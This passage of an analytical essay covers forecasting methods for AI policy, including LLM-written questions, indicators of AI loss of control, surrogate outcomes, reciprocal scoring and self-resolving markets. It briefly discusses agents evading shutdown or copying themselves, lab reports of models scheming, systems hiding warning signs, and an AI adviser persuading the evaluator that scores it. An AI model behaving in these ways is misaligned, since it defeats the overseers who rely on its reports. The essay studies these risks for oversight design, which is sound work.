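|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.07 / 0.30 = 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.014 / 0.02 = 0.70 |

Nechepurenko proves that the effect of a fixed error grows without limit as the condition's probability approaches zero. Errors that change both forecasts in the same proportion cancel out, so an adviser who halves both 0.06 and 0.30 still gets 0.20. But few people can reliably tell a chance of 0.004 from one of 0.014. For unlikely laws, it is safer to ask for the conditional forecast directly.

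Scores on joint questions also provide less information than they appear to. Suppose two advisers both give the law a 0.30 chance, but one puts the chance of a break-in given the law at 0.20 and the other at 0.40. Their joint forecasts are 0.06 and 0.12. If the law fails, their Brier scores are 0.0036 and 0.0144, so the first adviser scores better even though their disagreement about the law's consequences can be tested only when the law is in force. One advantage of joint questions is that they also score the adviser's view of whether the law would pass, which an ordinary conditional pair leaves out.

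### Language models that write and resolve questions

Writing many careful questions takes a lot of work, and language models can now do much of it. Bosse and colleagues drew their test of decomposition from 1,499 questions produced by such a system. Its agents turned news articles and company forecasts into 14,073 draft questions. Other agents discarded any that they did not rate "great" for both quality and clarity, or that another agent might be unable to resolve.

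An expert later resolved 100 of the surviving questions by hand and found three that should be annulled. One lacked data because of a US government shutdown, and the other two relied on sources that did not publish the required figures. Bosse and colleagues therefore estimate that about 96 per cent of the questions are verifiable, with a plausible range from 92 to 99 per cent. They compare this favourably with Metaculus, which has historically annulled about 8 per cent of its questions. But their questions all ran for only a few months, so the sources had less time to disappear. Other experts judged 12 of 149 questions (8 per cent) ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and a further 25 trivial or uninteresting.

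When models drafted questions without web research, they invented sources or wrote outdated questions, such as whether a space mission already postponed to 2026 would fly by the end of 2025. Even among the finished questions, those about whether a large institution would soon carry out an announced plan almost always resolved as no, so an adviser could score well on them by always predicting delay.

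Other systems also discard most of their draft questions. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had one model write about 745,000 questions with answers from news articles. A second model marked 60 per cent of them invalid, usually because the article did not clearly settle the answer. Over 40 per cent of the questions selected after that check still gave away something about the answer. The final set contained 7 per cent of the original questions, although some were removed for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a limit of one question per article.

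In *Paper-to-Forecast*, Hillebrandt (2026) reduced more than 300 draft questions from research papers and similar sources to 16, partly by ranking them for importance. One agent in the pipeline checks that each question has an observable event, a date, public evidence and only yes or no as possible results. Another looks for plausible events that would make the wording ambiguous. Such an agent might have flagged the possibility of the October law in the break-in example.

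Models resolve questions on politics less reliably than questions on sport. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites accuracy of 99.7 per cent on sports but only 84 to 85 per cent on politics and cryptocurrency. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), these results came from testing GPT-4o, an older model, on 1,660 Polymarket questions, while answers that people proposed to the platform's settlement system were right 98.2 per cent of the time.

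Bosse and colleagues did better with newer models. They used three Gemini 3 Pro agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 to break ties. They estimate an error rate of 4.9 per cent, based on four mistakes in the 100 questions the expert checked. Two of the mistakes were failures to annul a question, and the Gemini agents alone would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. This is worrying for conditional questions, where "void" is often the right answer.

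The agents also struggled to establish that something had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions lists. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they found no news of it and did not search the official database. The break-in question is difficult for the same reason, since resolving it as "no" requires establishing that neither the agency nor any court confirmed a break-in in eighteen months. The analyst can make this easier by naming one public register where every finding must appear.

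Models might also help settle disputes. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found them poor at predicting which Polymarket questions people would dispute, but consistent at judging the disputes afterwards. A model's approval of a draft question is therefore weak evidence that nobody will dispute it.

These error rates come almost entirely from questions without conditions. Bosse and colleagues suggest that conditional questions about policies are perhaps the most promising next step. A resolver has to judge both the condition and the outcome correctly. If it made independent errors on 5 per cent of each, it would make at least one error on nearly 10 per cent of the questions whose condition held. For a few important questions, a government can have a person check both. In Bosse and colleagues' study, an expert with help from AI took an average of 13 minutes per question.

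## Choosing early indicators of long-run outcomes

In the evaluator example, the government's ultimate question, meaning the long-run outcome that matters to the decision maker, is whether people will permanently lose control of powerful AI systems by 2050. The government can't wait until then to judge the access law, so the analyst needs an intermediate indicator, which is an observable event or quantity that resolves soon and gives evidence about the ultimate question.

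She chooses a serious incident, which counts as having occurred if an official body confirms by 31 December 2028 that a listed developer's AI agent broke into another organisation's systems, copied itself without permission or evaded a shutdown. This covers more than the break-ins in the earlier pair of questions, so the adviser gives it a higher chance, 50 per cent with the access law and 60 per cent without it. The law still has a 30 per cent chance of being in force, so the overall chance of an incident is 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.57.

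### How far an indicator can move a forecast

The adviser puts the chance of permanent loss of control at 5 per cent and would raise it to 7 per cent after a serious incident. By the rule for recombining branches, the current probability must equal the average of the probabilities after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. The chance of an incident is 57 per cent, so if x is the forecast without one, then 0.05 = 0.57 × 0.07 + 0.43x, and x must be 0.0101 / 0.43, or about 2.35 per cent.

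The rule holds because an adviser whose forecast would rise whatever happened should have raised it already. It also limits how far a likely event can raise the forecast. If an incident has a 57 per cent chance of happening, it can't raise a 5 per cent forecast above 0.05 / 0.57, or 8.8 per cent, because the futures with an incident would then account for more than the 5 per cent risk the adviser sees overall.

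The expected shift is the average distance the forecast will move once the answer is in. It is 0.57 × 2 + 0.43 × 2.65, or about 2.28 percentage points. Each answer always contributes half of that, because the probability-weighted rise and fall must cancel out. A period without incidents is therefore evidence too, and it would move the forecast further because the adviser thinks it is less likely.

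Under Bayes' rule, neither answer changes the forecast very much. By the adviser's numbers, a serious incident happens in 80 per cent of the futures in which people eventually lose control and in 56 per cent of those in which they don't. Better evidence would be an event that is common before a loss of control and rare otherwise.

### How experts built conditional trees

The analyst could ask people who know the subject what would change their minds. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) did this in *Conditional Trees* for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction (a world population below 5,000) by 2100. Between May 2022 and October 2023 they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). The experts were especially worried, and 13 of the 21 put the risk above 10 per cent.

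A conditional tree starts from today's forecast and branches on one indicator after another, with a revised forecast at the end of each branch. McCaslin and colleagues built such trees by interviewing experts for about an hour each. The expert first gave a probability of extinction. She then listed events that she thought had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and that would greatly raise her forecast if they did. She picked the best of these events, gave a new forecast assuming it happened, and repeated the exercise for two later dates. McCaslin and colleagues offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

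A separate team wrote the questions so that a stranger could settle them, which spared the experts from having to do so. The team also adjusted some thresholds to make the answers less certain in advance. This was necessary partly because experts tended to suggest dramatic but improbable events. The team produced 75 questions, some without full resolution criteria.

Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute forecasting each question. The researchers used these forecasts and other ratings to pick a short list, and the same superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question on it. Eleven concerned experts each answered a few questions chosen at random from the list, so each question that went to them had only four to six expert answers. The superforecasters' average estimate of the extinction risk was 0.25 per cent and the experts' was about 17 per cent.

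### The value of information

McCaslin and colleagues scored each indicator by how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction its answer would remove on average. Their measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is zero when the probability p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half. The value of information is the entropy of the current forecast minus the average entropy after the answer. McCaslin and colleagues divide this by the current entropy to get a percentage. An indicator that would settle the ultimate question scores 100 and one that would leave the forecast unchanged scores 0. Without the division, people with very low forecasts would find every indicator nearly worthless, because they have little uncertainty to lose.

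In the evaluator example, the entropy of the adviser's forecast is 0.1985 now and would average 0.1924 once the incident question is answered, so the answer would remove about 3.1 per cent of the uncertainty on average. The next table compares this question with a much rarer indicator, a disaster in which AI kills a million people.

| Indicator | Chance | Forecast if it occurs | Forecast if not | Expected shift | Uncertainty removed |
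|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | 57% | 7% | 2.35% | 2.28 points | 3.1% |
| AI kills a million people | 1% | 40% | 4.65% | 0.70 points | 2.9% |

The serious-incident question is over three times as informative as the disaster question when measured by expected shift, but the two are nearly equal when measured by entropy, which gives extra weight to large changes. Both measures are valid, but a government that has to decide soon has reason to prefer expected shift, because there is a 99 per cent chance that the disaster question will barely move the forecast.

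### Which indicators scored best

The study's results show the same preference for dramatic events. The table gives the average percentage of uncertainty that each group expected a selection of indicators to remove.

| Indicator | Due by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
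| AI systems shut many people out of voting, travel, their savings or similar | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system that was seeking power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| High spending on AI, with little progress or political interest in safety | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
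| No AI system is both very capable and aligned (pursuing the goals its developers intend) | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI matches human intelligence | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Individual forecasters differed a lot from the averages. The shut-out question scored highly among superforecasters because of one person, who thought the event only 0.5 per cent likely but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent if it happened. Futures with a shut-out therefore made up half of that person's total risk (0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005), and the question removed 25 per cent of their uncertainty. For the other seven superforecasters, it removed about 0.5 per cent on average. The superforecasters agreed most about the pathogen question, although nobody scored it above 5.2 per cent. None of the differences between individual indicators was statistically significant after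 McCaslin and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

The experts found the later indicators much more informative than the early ones (5.9 per cent on average, compared with 0.63 per cent for those due by 2030). But an event in 2070 can be excellent evidence about 2100 and still come too late to help a government that is deciding on a law now.

The experts' ratings were also hard to predict. Five colleagues who had worked closely with concerned experts tried, and for the 2030 questions their predictions tended to run opposite to the actual ratings. With so few experts this could be chance, but it is consistent with the earlier finding that language models are poor at identifying their own cruxes.

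### Comparison with popular forecasting questions

McCaslin and colleagues also had the superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Of the 13 tree questions the superforecasters rated, nine scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, the tree questions were on average nine times as informative, a difference that chance would produce about one time in forty. Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two questions popular with traders, one about chess-playing language models and the other about AI-made films, scored 0.00 per cent.

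This shows that popularity is a bad guide to how informative a question is about extinction, since people on forecasting platforms choose questions for other reasons. It is weaker evidence that the interviews produce better questions, because most of the tree questions had already passed a filter based on ratings from the same superforecasters, while the platform questions had only been popular. To check the filter, the researchers included two randomly chosen tree questions that had been rated poorly. One, on whether AI systems would buy goods autonomously, ranked 20th out of the 23 questions, and the other ranked 13th. Much of the tree questions' advantage may therefore come from writing many questions and discarding most of them, which an analyst could do more cheaply with a language model.

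Indicators can also overlap, so seven of the superforecasters gave forecasts for all sixteen combinations of four high-scoring ones. They expected the average risk to rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four events happened, and to fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. The starting level was now 0.94 per cent, up from 0.25 per cent the previous summer, because two people had raised their own estimates about fourfold. The researchers suggest that recent events, or the exercise of thinking through the combinations, may have changed their minds. For thirteen of the fifteen indicators in the main ratings, the superforecasters had expected a smaller rise than this if the event happened.

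All these scores measure what people think would change their minds. They may be wrong about that, and what would persuade them may be poor evidence. Many of the forecasters initially gave probabilities of extinction after the indicator that exceeded the upper limit described earlier, implying more risk than their overall forecasts allowed. The survey software caught these errors and asked forecasters to correct them, but consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that people can forecast accurately over such long periods or make good conditional forecasts.

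### When the two sides value different indicators

Indicators could also help settle a dispute, if both sides agreed in advance on which ones would change their forecasts. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the trees study, brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for events before 2030 that would change their forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent, but many participants did not attribute the changes to the arguments they had heard.

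The two groups mostly wanted to know different things, so researching one side's questions would often not change the other side's views. The concerned group's best indicators were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Both groups did care about whether evaluators such as METR, which tests AI systems, would find that these systems had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would respond to a real demonstration, and several years without one would reassure the concerned group.

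Still, one of the best indicators was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap (1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair). The averaging rule helps explain why. If both sides agree on how likely an indicator is, they can't expect learning whether it occurred to bring them closer on average, because each side's average forecast afterwards equals its forecast now. The gap should shrink only if they disagree about how likely the indicator is. Suppose the concerned side thinks it 80 per cent likely, the sceptics think it 10 per cent likely, and the concerned side would lower its forecast from 20 to 4 per cent if it didn't occur. The sceptics then expect most of the dispute to disappear by 2030. An analyst who wants to settle an argument should therefore look for early events to which the two sides assign very different probabilities, even if other events would be more informative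 to either side alone.

The same event can also raise one person's forecast and lower another's. In the trees study, the experts said that their estimate of extinction risk would rise if there were no capable, aligned AI by 2070, but the superforecasters' estimate would have fallen on average. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters saw this as a sign that very capable AI had not arrived at all. A disaster caused by AI suggests that AI is dangerous, but it may also frighten governments into acting. In a discussion of the trees study, the Forecasting Research Institute said that the concerned group in its other project would lower their estimate of the risk after a series of escalating disasters, mostly because of the likely response. The analyst should therefore ask the adviser for a forecast conditional on each possible answer, rather than assume that bad news raises the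 estimated risk.

### From evidence to the effect of a law

An indicator can be good evidence about an outcome but a bad guide to whether a policy changes that outcome. Yellow fingers are a sign of smoking and so predict lung cancer, but cleaning them doesn't lower the risk. McCaslin and colleagues did not require their indicators to cause the outcomes they predict, which is reasonable for early warning. But the government wants to know whether a law that reduces serious incidents also reduces the risk of losing control.

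Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial would take decades to show who lives longer. They often measure a surrogate instead, an early result such as tumour size that stands in for the final outcome. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. It must predict the final outcome, and once researchers know its value, also knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve the prediction.

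For the access law, this means that the chance of losing control must be 7 per cent after an incident and 2.35 per cent without one, whether or not the law is in force. The law's effect then follows from its effect on incidents:

| | Chance of a serious incident | Chance of permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Without the law | 60% | 0.6 × 7% + 0.4 × 2.35% = 5.14% |
| With the law | 50% | 0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × 2.35% = 4.67% |

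Cutting the chance of an incident by 10 points therefore cuts the ultimate risk by about 0.47 points. This holds only if the law affects the ultimate risk only through incidents. If evaluators also find flaws that would have caused a disaster in 2040 but no incident before 2029, the law reduces the risk by more than 0.47 points. If developers rely on the evaluators and neglect their own tests, it may reduce the risk by less.

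A single indicator will rarely capture everything a policy does, so it helps to use several. In 2019 the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang proposed a surrogate index, which combines many early results into one prediction of the long-run outcome. The researcher first uses data on people whose early and late results are both known to estimate how the early results predict the late one. She then predicts the late result for each person in an experiment that has only early results so far, and compares the predictions for the treated and untreated groups. For a job-training programme in California, six quarters of employment data were enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years.

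The method works only if the policy affects late results entirely through the early results taken together, and if the link between early and late results is the same in both sets of data. Job training suits it because many people's careers are on record. There is no record of places where loss of control over AI happened and places where it did not, so the link has to come from someone's judgement. The adviser's 7 and 2.35 per cent replace the fitted relationship, and the calculated 0.47 points is no more reliable than those two opinions.

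Even a plausible surrogate can mislead about the direction of an effect. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. In the 1980s, doctors knew that certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predicted death, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them. But in a randomised trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo, because the drugs harmed patients in ways that the heartbeat measurements did not capture.

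Prentice's criterion rules this out if incidents are associated with higher risk. But checking the criterion requires data on the policy and the final outcome together, which the researcher lacked. Experience with similar policies can make the assumption more credible but can't prove it.

### Reporting, targets and new conditions

The number of confirmed incidents depends on how hard people look as well as on what AI agents do. Outside evaluators will look harder, so the number may rise while the danger falls. Suppose, contrary to the adviser's forecast, that the law raises the chance of a confirmed incident from 60 to 80 per cent because fewer incidents stay hidden. Developers learn from the incidents that are discovered, and the chance of losing control falls to 4 per cent after a confirmed incident and 1 per cent without one. The overall risk of losing control is then 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1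 = 3.4 per cent, compared with 5.14 per cent without the law. Someone who combined the new 80 per cent chance of an incident with the old risks of 7 per cent after an incident and 2.35 per cent without one would calculate 6.07 per cent and wrongly conclude that the law had made things worse.

The opposite can happen if the government turns the indicator into a target, for instance by fining developers for every confirmed incident. Suppose developers respond by hiding half of the incidents that would have come to light, and change nothing else. The chance of a confirmed incident falls from 60 to 30 per cent. The old figures would imply that the ultimate risk had fallen by 1.4 points, but it is still 5.14 per cent. The chance of losing control given a clean record has risen from 2.35 to about 4.3 per cent, because clean records now include futures with hidden incidents. Economists call this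 Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control.

The analyst can partly protect the indicator by keeping the amount of searching constant, for example by asking how many systems fail a fixed set of tests that the same outside team runs each year. She could record who discovered each incident, since a rise in incidents that developers report themselves may only reflect better reporting. It also helps to keep a few indicators that carry no fines or rewards. Developers could still train their systems to pass the fixed tests, so the tests need some secret or changing parts, which makes results harder to compare from year to year.

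An indicator's past relation to an outcome can also fail because AI itself changes. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the most dangerous systems will probably be good at not giving warnings. The adviser's figures imply that a confirmed incident comes first in 80 per cent of futures with a loss of control. Suppose more capable agents hid their behaviour well enough to reduce that share to 50 per cent, while the share of safe futures with an incident stayed at 56 per cent. An incident would then lower the forecast of a loss of control from 5 to 4.5 per cent, and a quiet period would raise it to 5.6. An adviser who uses an indicator over several years should therefore restate what each answer would imply for the forecast as the systems change.

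### Indicators that have begun to resolve

Few of these AI-risk indicators have had time to resolve. The earliest deadline among the 75 tree questions is in 2026, and the questions that forecasters rated in detail run to 2030 or later. Some can resolve as yes before their deadlines, including one about deceptive AI. The expert who suggested it had in mind a system already in use that acted deceptively, followed by an investigation that found the deception was not accidental. Under the final wording, a public report from a top laboratory that one of its state-of-the-art systems behaved deceptively also counts.

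In September 2025, OpenAI reported that controlled tests of several leading models, including its own, had found behaviour consistent with scheming, which means pretending to share the developers' goals while pursuing others. This comes close to a yes if the question is read literally, but it was a laboratory result and nothing like the incident the expert described. The superforecasters had given the question a 32 per cent chance and said on average that a yes would roughly triple their estimate of extinction risk. The experts had given it a 66 per cent chance, and a yes would hardly have changed their estimate of that risk. If the superforecasters were imagining a costly incident, a yes based on a laboratory report should raise their estimate much less than they said.

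There is more evidence about AI capabilities. In 2022 the same institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters forecast both near-term events and threats to humanity. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent chance to results on standard AI tests that then occurred. This makes their forecasts of AI progress less credible. But the superforecasters in the trees study had said that even human-level AI by 2040 would barely change their average estimate of extinction risk, so by their own account faster progress gives them little reason to revise it. The experts would have raised theirs by about 40 per cent.

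Most of the questions from the 2023 dispute between sceptics and concerned participants resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much people should then trust the more accurate side's forecasts for 2100. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction, four of the indicators from the trees study, and extinction conditional on each indicator. Some of the indicator forecasts will be scored by 2030, but the conditional forecasts of extinction can remain open until 2100.

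## Scoring forecasts whose outcome will not be known

Some of the adviser's forecasts are ones that no indicator will settle in time to be useful. One is the chance of permanent loss of control by 2050. Another is the chance of a shutdown failure under whichever option the government rejects, since that forecast is void. The analyst can score these only by using somebody's judgement in place of the outcome.

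The simplest replacement is a panel. Suppose that in 2029 the government asks five experts for their own probability of a loss of control by 2050, and scores the adviser by the squared distance between its forecast and the panel's average. Write p for the adviser's report and r for the panel's answer. The adviser's expected penalty is

E[(p − r)²] = (p − E[r])² + Var(r).

The adviser can't change the second term, so it does best by reporting E[r], the answer it expects from the panel. If it believes the probability is 5 per cent but expects the panel to say 2 per cent, it should report 2 per cent. It should report its own belief only if it expects the panel to agree with it on average. By the averaging rule, a rational adviser would expect this agreement from a panel that knew everything the adviser knows and more.

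A real panel may know less than the adviser. It also has little reason to work hard, because nobody scores the panel.

### Predicting another group's forecast

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to score the panel too. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into groups that can't communicate, and asks each forecaster to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. In the evaluator example, the groups would forecast the chance of a shutdown failure with and without the access requirement. If the other group's median with the requirement were 0.20, the adviser's 0.16 would get a penalty of 0.04² = 0.0016, even if the government had left access voluntary.

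Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the method using the Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If everyone expects others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the Schelling point.

But a lazy answer can also be stable. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Once everyone expects one of these answers, no one gains by giving a different one. To rule out the first two, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one forecaster always works hard and the others know this, that the prize is worth the effort, and that everyone who works hard expects to reach the same answer.

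That argument relies on a prize that a single dissenter can spoil. When the target is the median of a group of twelve, one member working hard would barely change it, so the method depends on most of the group making an effort.

Forecasters also have a reason to hold back what only they know. Suppose both groups would say 5 per cent, but the adviser has found an untranslated document that raises its own estimate to 10. If it thinks the other group has a 20 per cent chance of finding the document, it expects that group's median to be about 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 per cent, and should say 6 rather than 10. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the document, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. Fifty copies of one AI model running similar searches could easily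 all miss it, because their chances would not be independent.

### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people (after exclusions) ten questions about the end of that month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly offered one group prizes for accuracy, measured by the Brier score, and another group prizes for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring). A control group could win prizes only by lottery. On a scale where lower is better and the control group's standard deviation is 1, the median error was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of values each person gave, Brier scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring (−0.61 versus −0.51).

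People who try to predict a good panel's forecasts seem to do almost as well as people who try to predict the outcomes themselves. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the actual outcomes, so the experiment doesn't test the harder case, in which the panel is itself only trying to predict another panel.

The second study came closer to that case. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19, first as things stood and then for each of 13 policies or bundles of policies, supposing the government adopted it immediately. The teams could not communicate, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 were very similar (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). The ban on gatherings of more than 50 people and the contact-tracing programme both ranked low, which fits later research.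 A three-week stay-at-home order ranked highest among single policies, although several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

The forecasts of total deaths are easier to check. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. A forecaster who had correctly said 379,000 would have lost money for being so far from the other team's forecast. The rankings could still be right, because an error in the total may affect every policy alike, but the teams' agreement is weak evidence of that.

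Afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from their beliefs, by about 15 per cent on average. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger et al.) proposes using the same method to judge how informative a question is or how insightful an explanation is, which no outcome would settle either.

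### Markets that settle themselves

Reciprocal scoring hides each group's forecasts from the other, which is why private information goes to waste. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let later forecasters see everything that earlier ones reported. Their market has four steps:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports and adds her own probability.
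2. After each report, the market stops with a fixed probability α.
3. When it stops, the final report takes the place of the outcome.
4. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee. The market pays everyone else according to how far she moved the forecast towards the final report.

If the forecast was q₀ before a forecaster arrived, she reports q, and the final report is r, she receives

r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)).

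Suppose the unit is 1,000 dollars and a forecaster raises the reported chance of a loss of control from 5 to 8 per cent. If the final report is 10 per cent, she gains about 18 dollars, and if it is 5 per cent, she loses about 7. A forecaster who repeats the previous number earns nothing, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. This is an advantage over reciprocal scoring, where a group can win prizes by agreeing on a thoughtless answer.

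The final forecaster is a good reference because she has seen the earlier reports and has evidence of her own. But an early forecaster might try to mislead her, since payments are larger when both are confident. Paying the last k forecasters a flat fee ensures that at least k people with fresh evidence report after anyone whose payment depends on the final report, and their evidence outweighs the early forecaster's attempt to mislead.

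The weaker each forecaster's evidence, the more people must report after her for honesty to be strictly her best strategy. Suppose the question starts at 50 per cent and each person has private evidence that points the right way 80 per cent of the time. The formula in Srinivasan and colleagues' paper then requires nine later reports. With α at 0.05, the market collects 20 reports on average, and a given forecaster has a 63 per cent chance (0.95⁹) that at least nine people follow her.

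Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that each forecaster does best by being honest if the others are honest and believe her. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, care only about their average payment, and start from the same probabilities. Each clue must lead to a different forecast, so that later forecasters can work out what earlier ones knew, and no clue can be almost worthless or almost conclusive. The clues must also be independent given the true answer, so that two people are misled together only by coincidence.

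### Paying for evidence

A final probability doesn't tell the government why anyone believes it. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, designed a market that pays forecasters for their evidence as well as for improving the forecast. A forecaster who changes the probability from q₀ to q and submits evidence expects to receive

β × D(q, q₀) + x × H(q).

D is how much she expects her forecast to improve on the last one, H is the entropy from the earlier discussion of indicators, and β is a multiplier that falls by x when she submits good evidence. Suppose her evidence lowers β from 100 to 90 dollars while the forecast is 50 per cent. She receives 10 × 0.693 = 6.93 dollars whatever the outcome, even if she doesn't change the forecast. At a forecast of 5 per cent, the same evidence would earn her 1.99 dollars on average, so evidence earns the most when the forecast is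 most uncertain. The organiser's total loss on a yes-or-no question can't exceed β's starting value times ln 2, which is 69 dollars here.

If an outside event settles the question, a forecaster does best by reporting honestly and submitting all her evidence. The organiser can also settle the question using only the submitted evidence. In that case, the market closes after a set number of items and draws the answer by a lottery that gives the better-supported side a higher chance. A forecaster can then gain by withholding evidence, but the organiser can make the possible gain arbitrarily small by making the lottery less sensitive to the evidence.

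This protection makes the outcome depend less on the evidence. Suppose 70 per cent of the items support the claim that the access law reduces risk. A sensitive lottery might settle on that answer with 98 per cent probability, and an insensitive one with 60 per cent. By Hossain and colleagues' bound, someone holding a tenth of the evidence could shift that probability by up to 50 percentage points in the sensitive lottery and by at most 5 in the insensitive one. The safer market therefore settles almost at random, and its price forecasts that near-random result. Hossain and colleagues answer that the organiser can ignore the lottery and use the evidence directly.

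Their main example is a contest between language models, in which each item of evidence is a test question that a model gets right or wrong. Counting items makes sense there, but for the access law it would give an anecdote as much weight as a careful comparison of twenty countries. Someone also has to reject false or duplicate evidence, and other traders are poor judges because they may have bets on the answer. Hossain and colleagues give this job to a language model and let traders stake money to challenge its decisions. They acknowledge that this model remains a central point of failure.

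### Keeping advice out of its own mark

An AI adviser usually produces a memo with arguments, forecasts and a recommendation, which is harder to score than a single probability. If a government used another language model to choose a policy based on the memo, judge later whether the advice was good, and set the payment, a persuasive memo might influence its own score. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes separating these jobs, which it calls *settlement factorization*. The memo may influence the decision, but it must not influence the label, which is the verdict or figure used to score the memo.

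For the access law, the government would first convert each memo into a standard record of its claims, sources, assumptions and forecasts. It would then choose a policy using all of these records, and publish its reasons. Later, an evaluator would judge each adviser from incident records, audits and the other advisers' reports, without seeing that adviser's own memo. Separate prompts for the decision and the evaluation aren't enough if the evaluator receives a summary the adviser wrote.

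Some influence will probably leak through anyway. Della Penna proves that honest advice is still the adviser's best choice if

γ > D + 2Lε.

Suppose the company selling the AI adviser is also an AI developer. It receives $1 million if a panel later finds that the adviser recommended the better option, and nothing otherwise. In the closest case the scheme has to handle, the adviser's evidence gives a 57.5 per cent chance that an uninfluenced panel would favour requiring access.

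| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| γ | The least that honest advice gains in expected payment over dishonest advice, if nothing leaks | $575,000 − $425,000 = $150,000 |
| D | The most that the company could gain outside the payment by changing the decision | $50,000, the cost of complying with the law |
| L | How much the payment can vary with the panel's verdict | $1,000,000 |
| ε | The leakage, or the most that the probability of a verdict can differ from what it would be with an uninfluenced panel | 0.03 |

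The right-hand side is 50,000 + 2 × 1,000,000 × 0.03 = 110,000 dollars, which is less than γ (150,000 dollars), so the guarantee of honesty holds. The leakage term is doubled because leakage can both lower the payment for honest advice and raise the payment for dishonest advice. If ε were 0.06, the right-hand side would be 170,000 dollars and the guarantee would fail. Doubling the payment would restore it, because γ would rise to 300,000 dollars and the right-hand side to 290,000. But if ε were 0.08, leakage alone could be worth 160,000 dollars, more than γ, and a larger payment would only increase the reward for manipulation. The government could instead settle a random share of cases with a carefully isolated panel. With ε at 0.08, that share would have to exceed 37.5 per cent.

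The condition is much harder to meet for probabilities, because small misreports cost little. In the earlier example, the company could change the government's choice by raising its forecast of a shutdown failure under the requirement from 0.16 to 0.20. Under a Brier score worth 1 million dollars, this would cost the company 0.04² × 1,000,000 = 1,600 dollars on average and save it 50,000 dollars.

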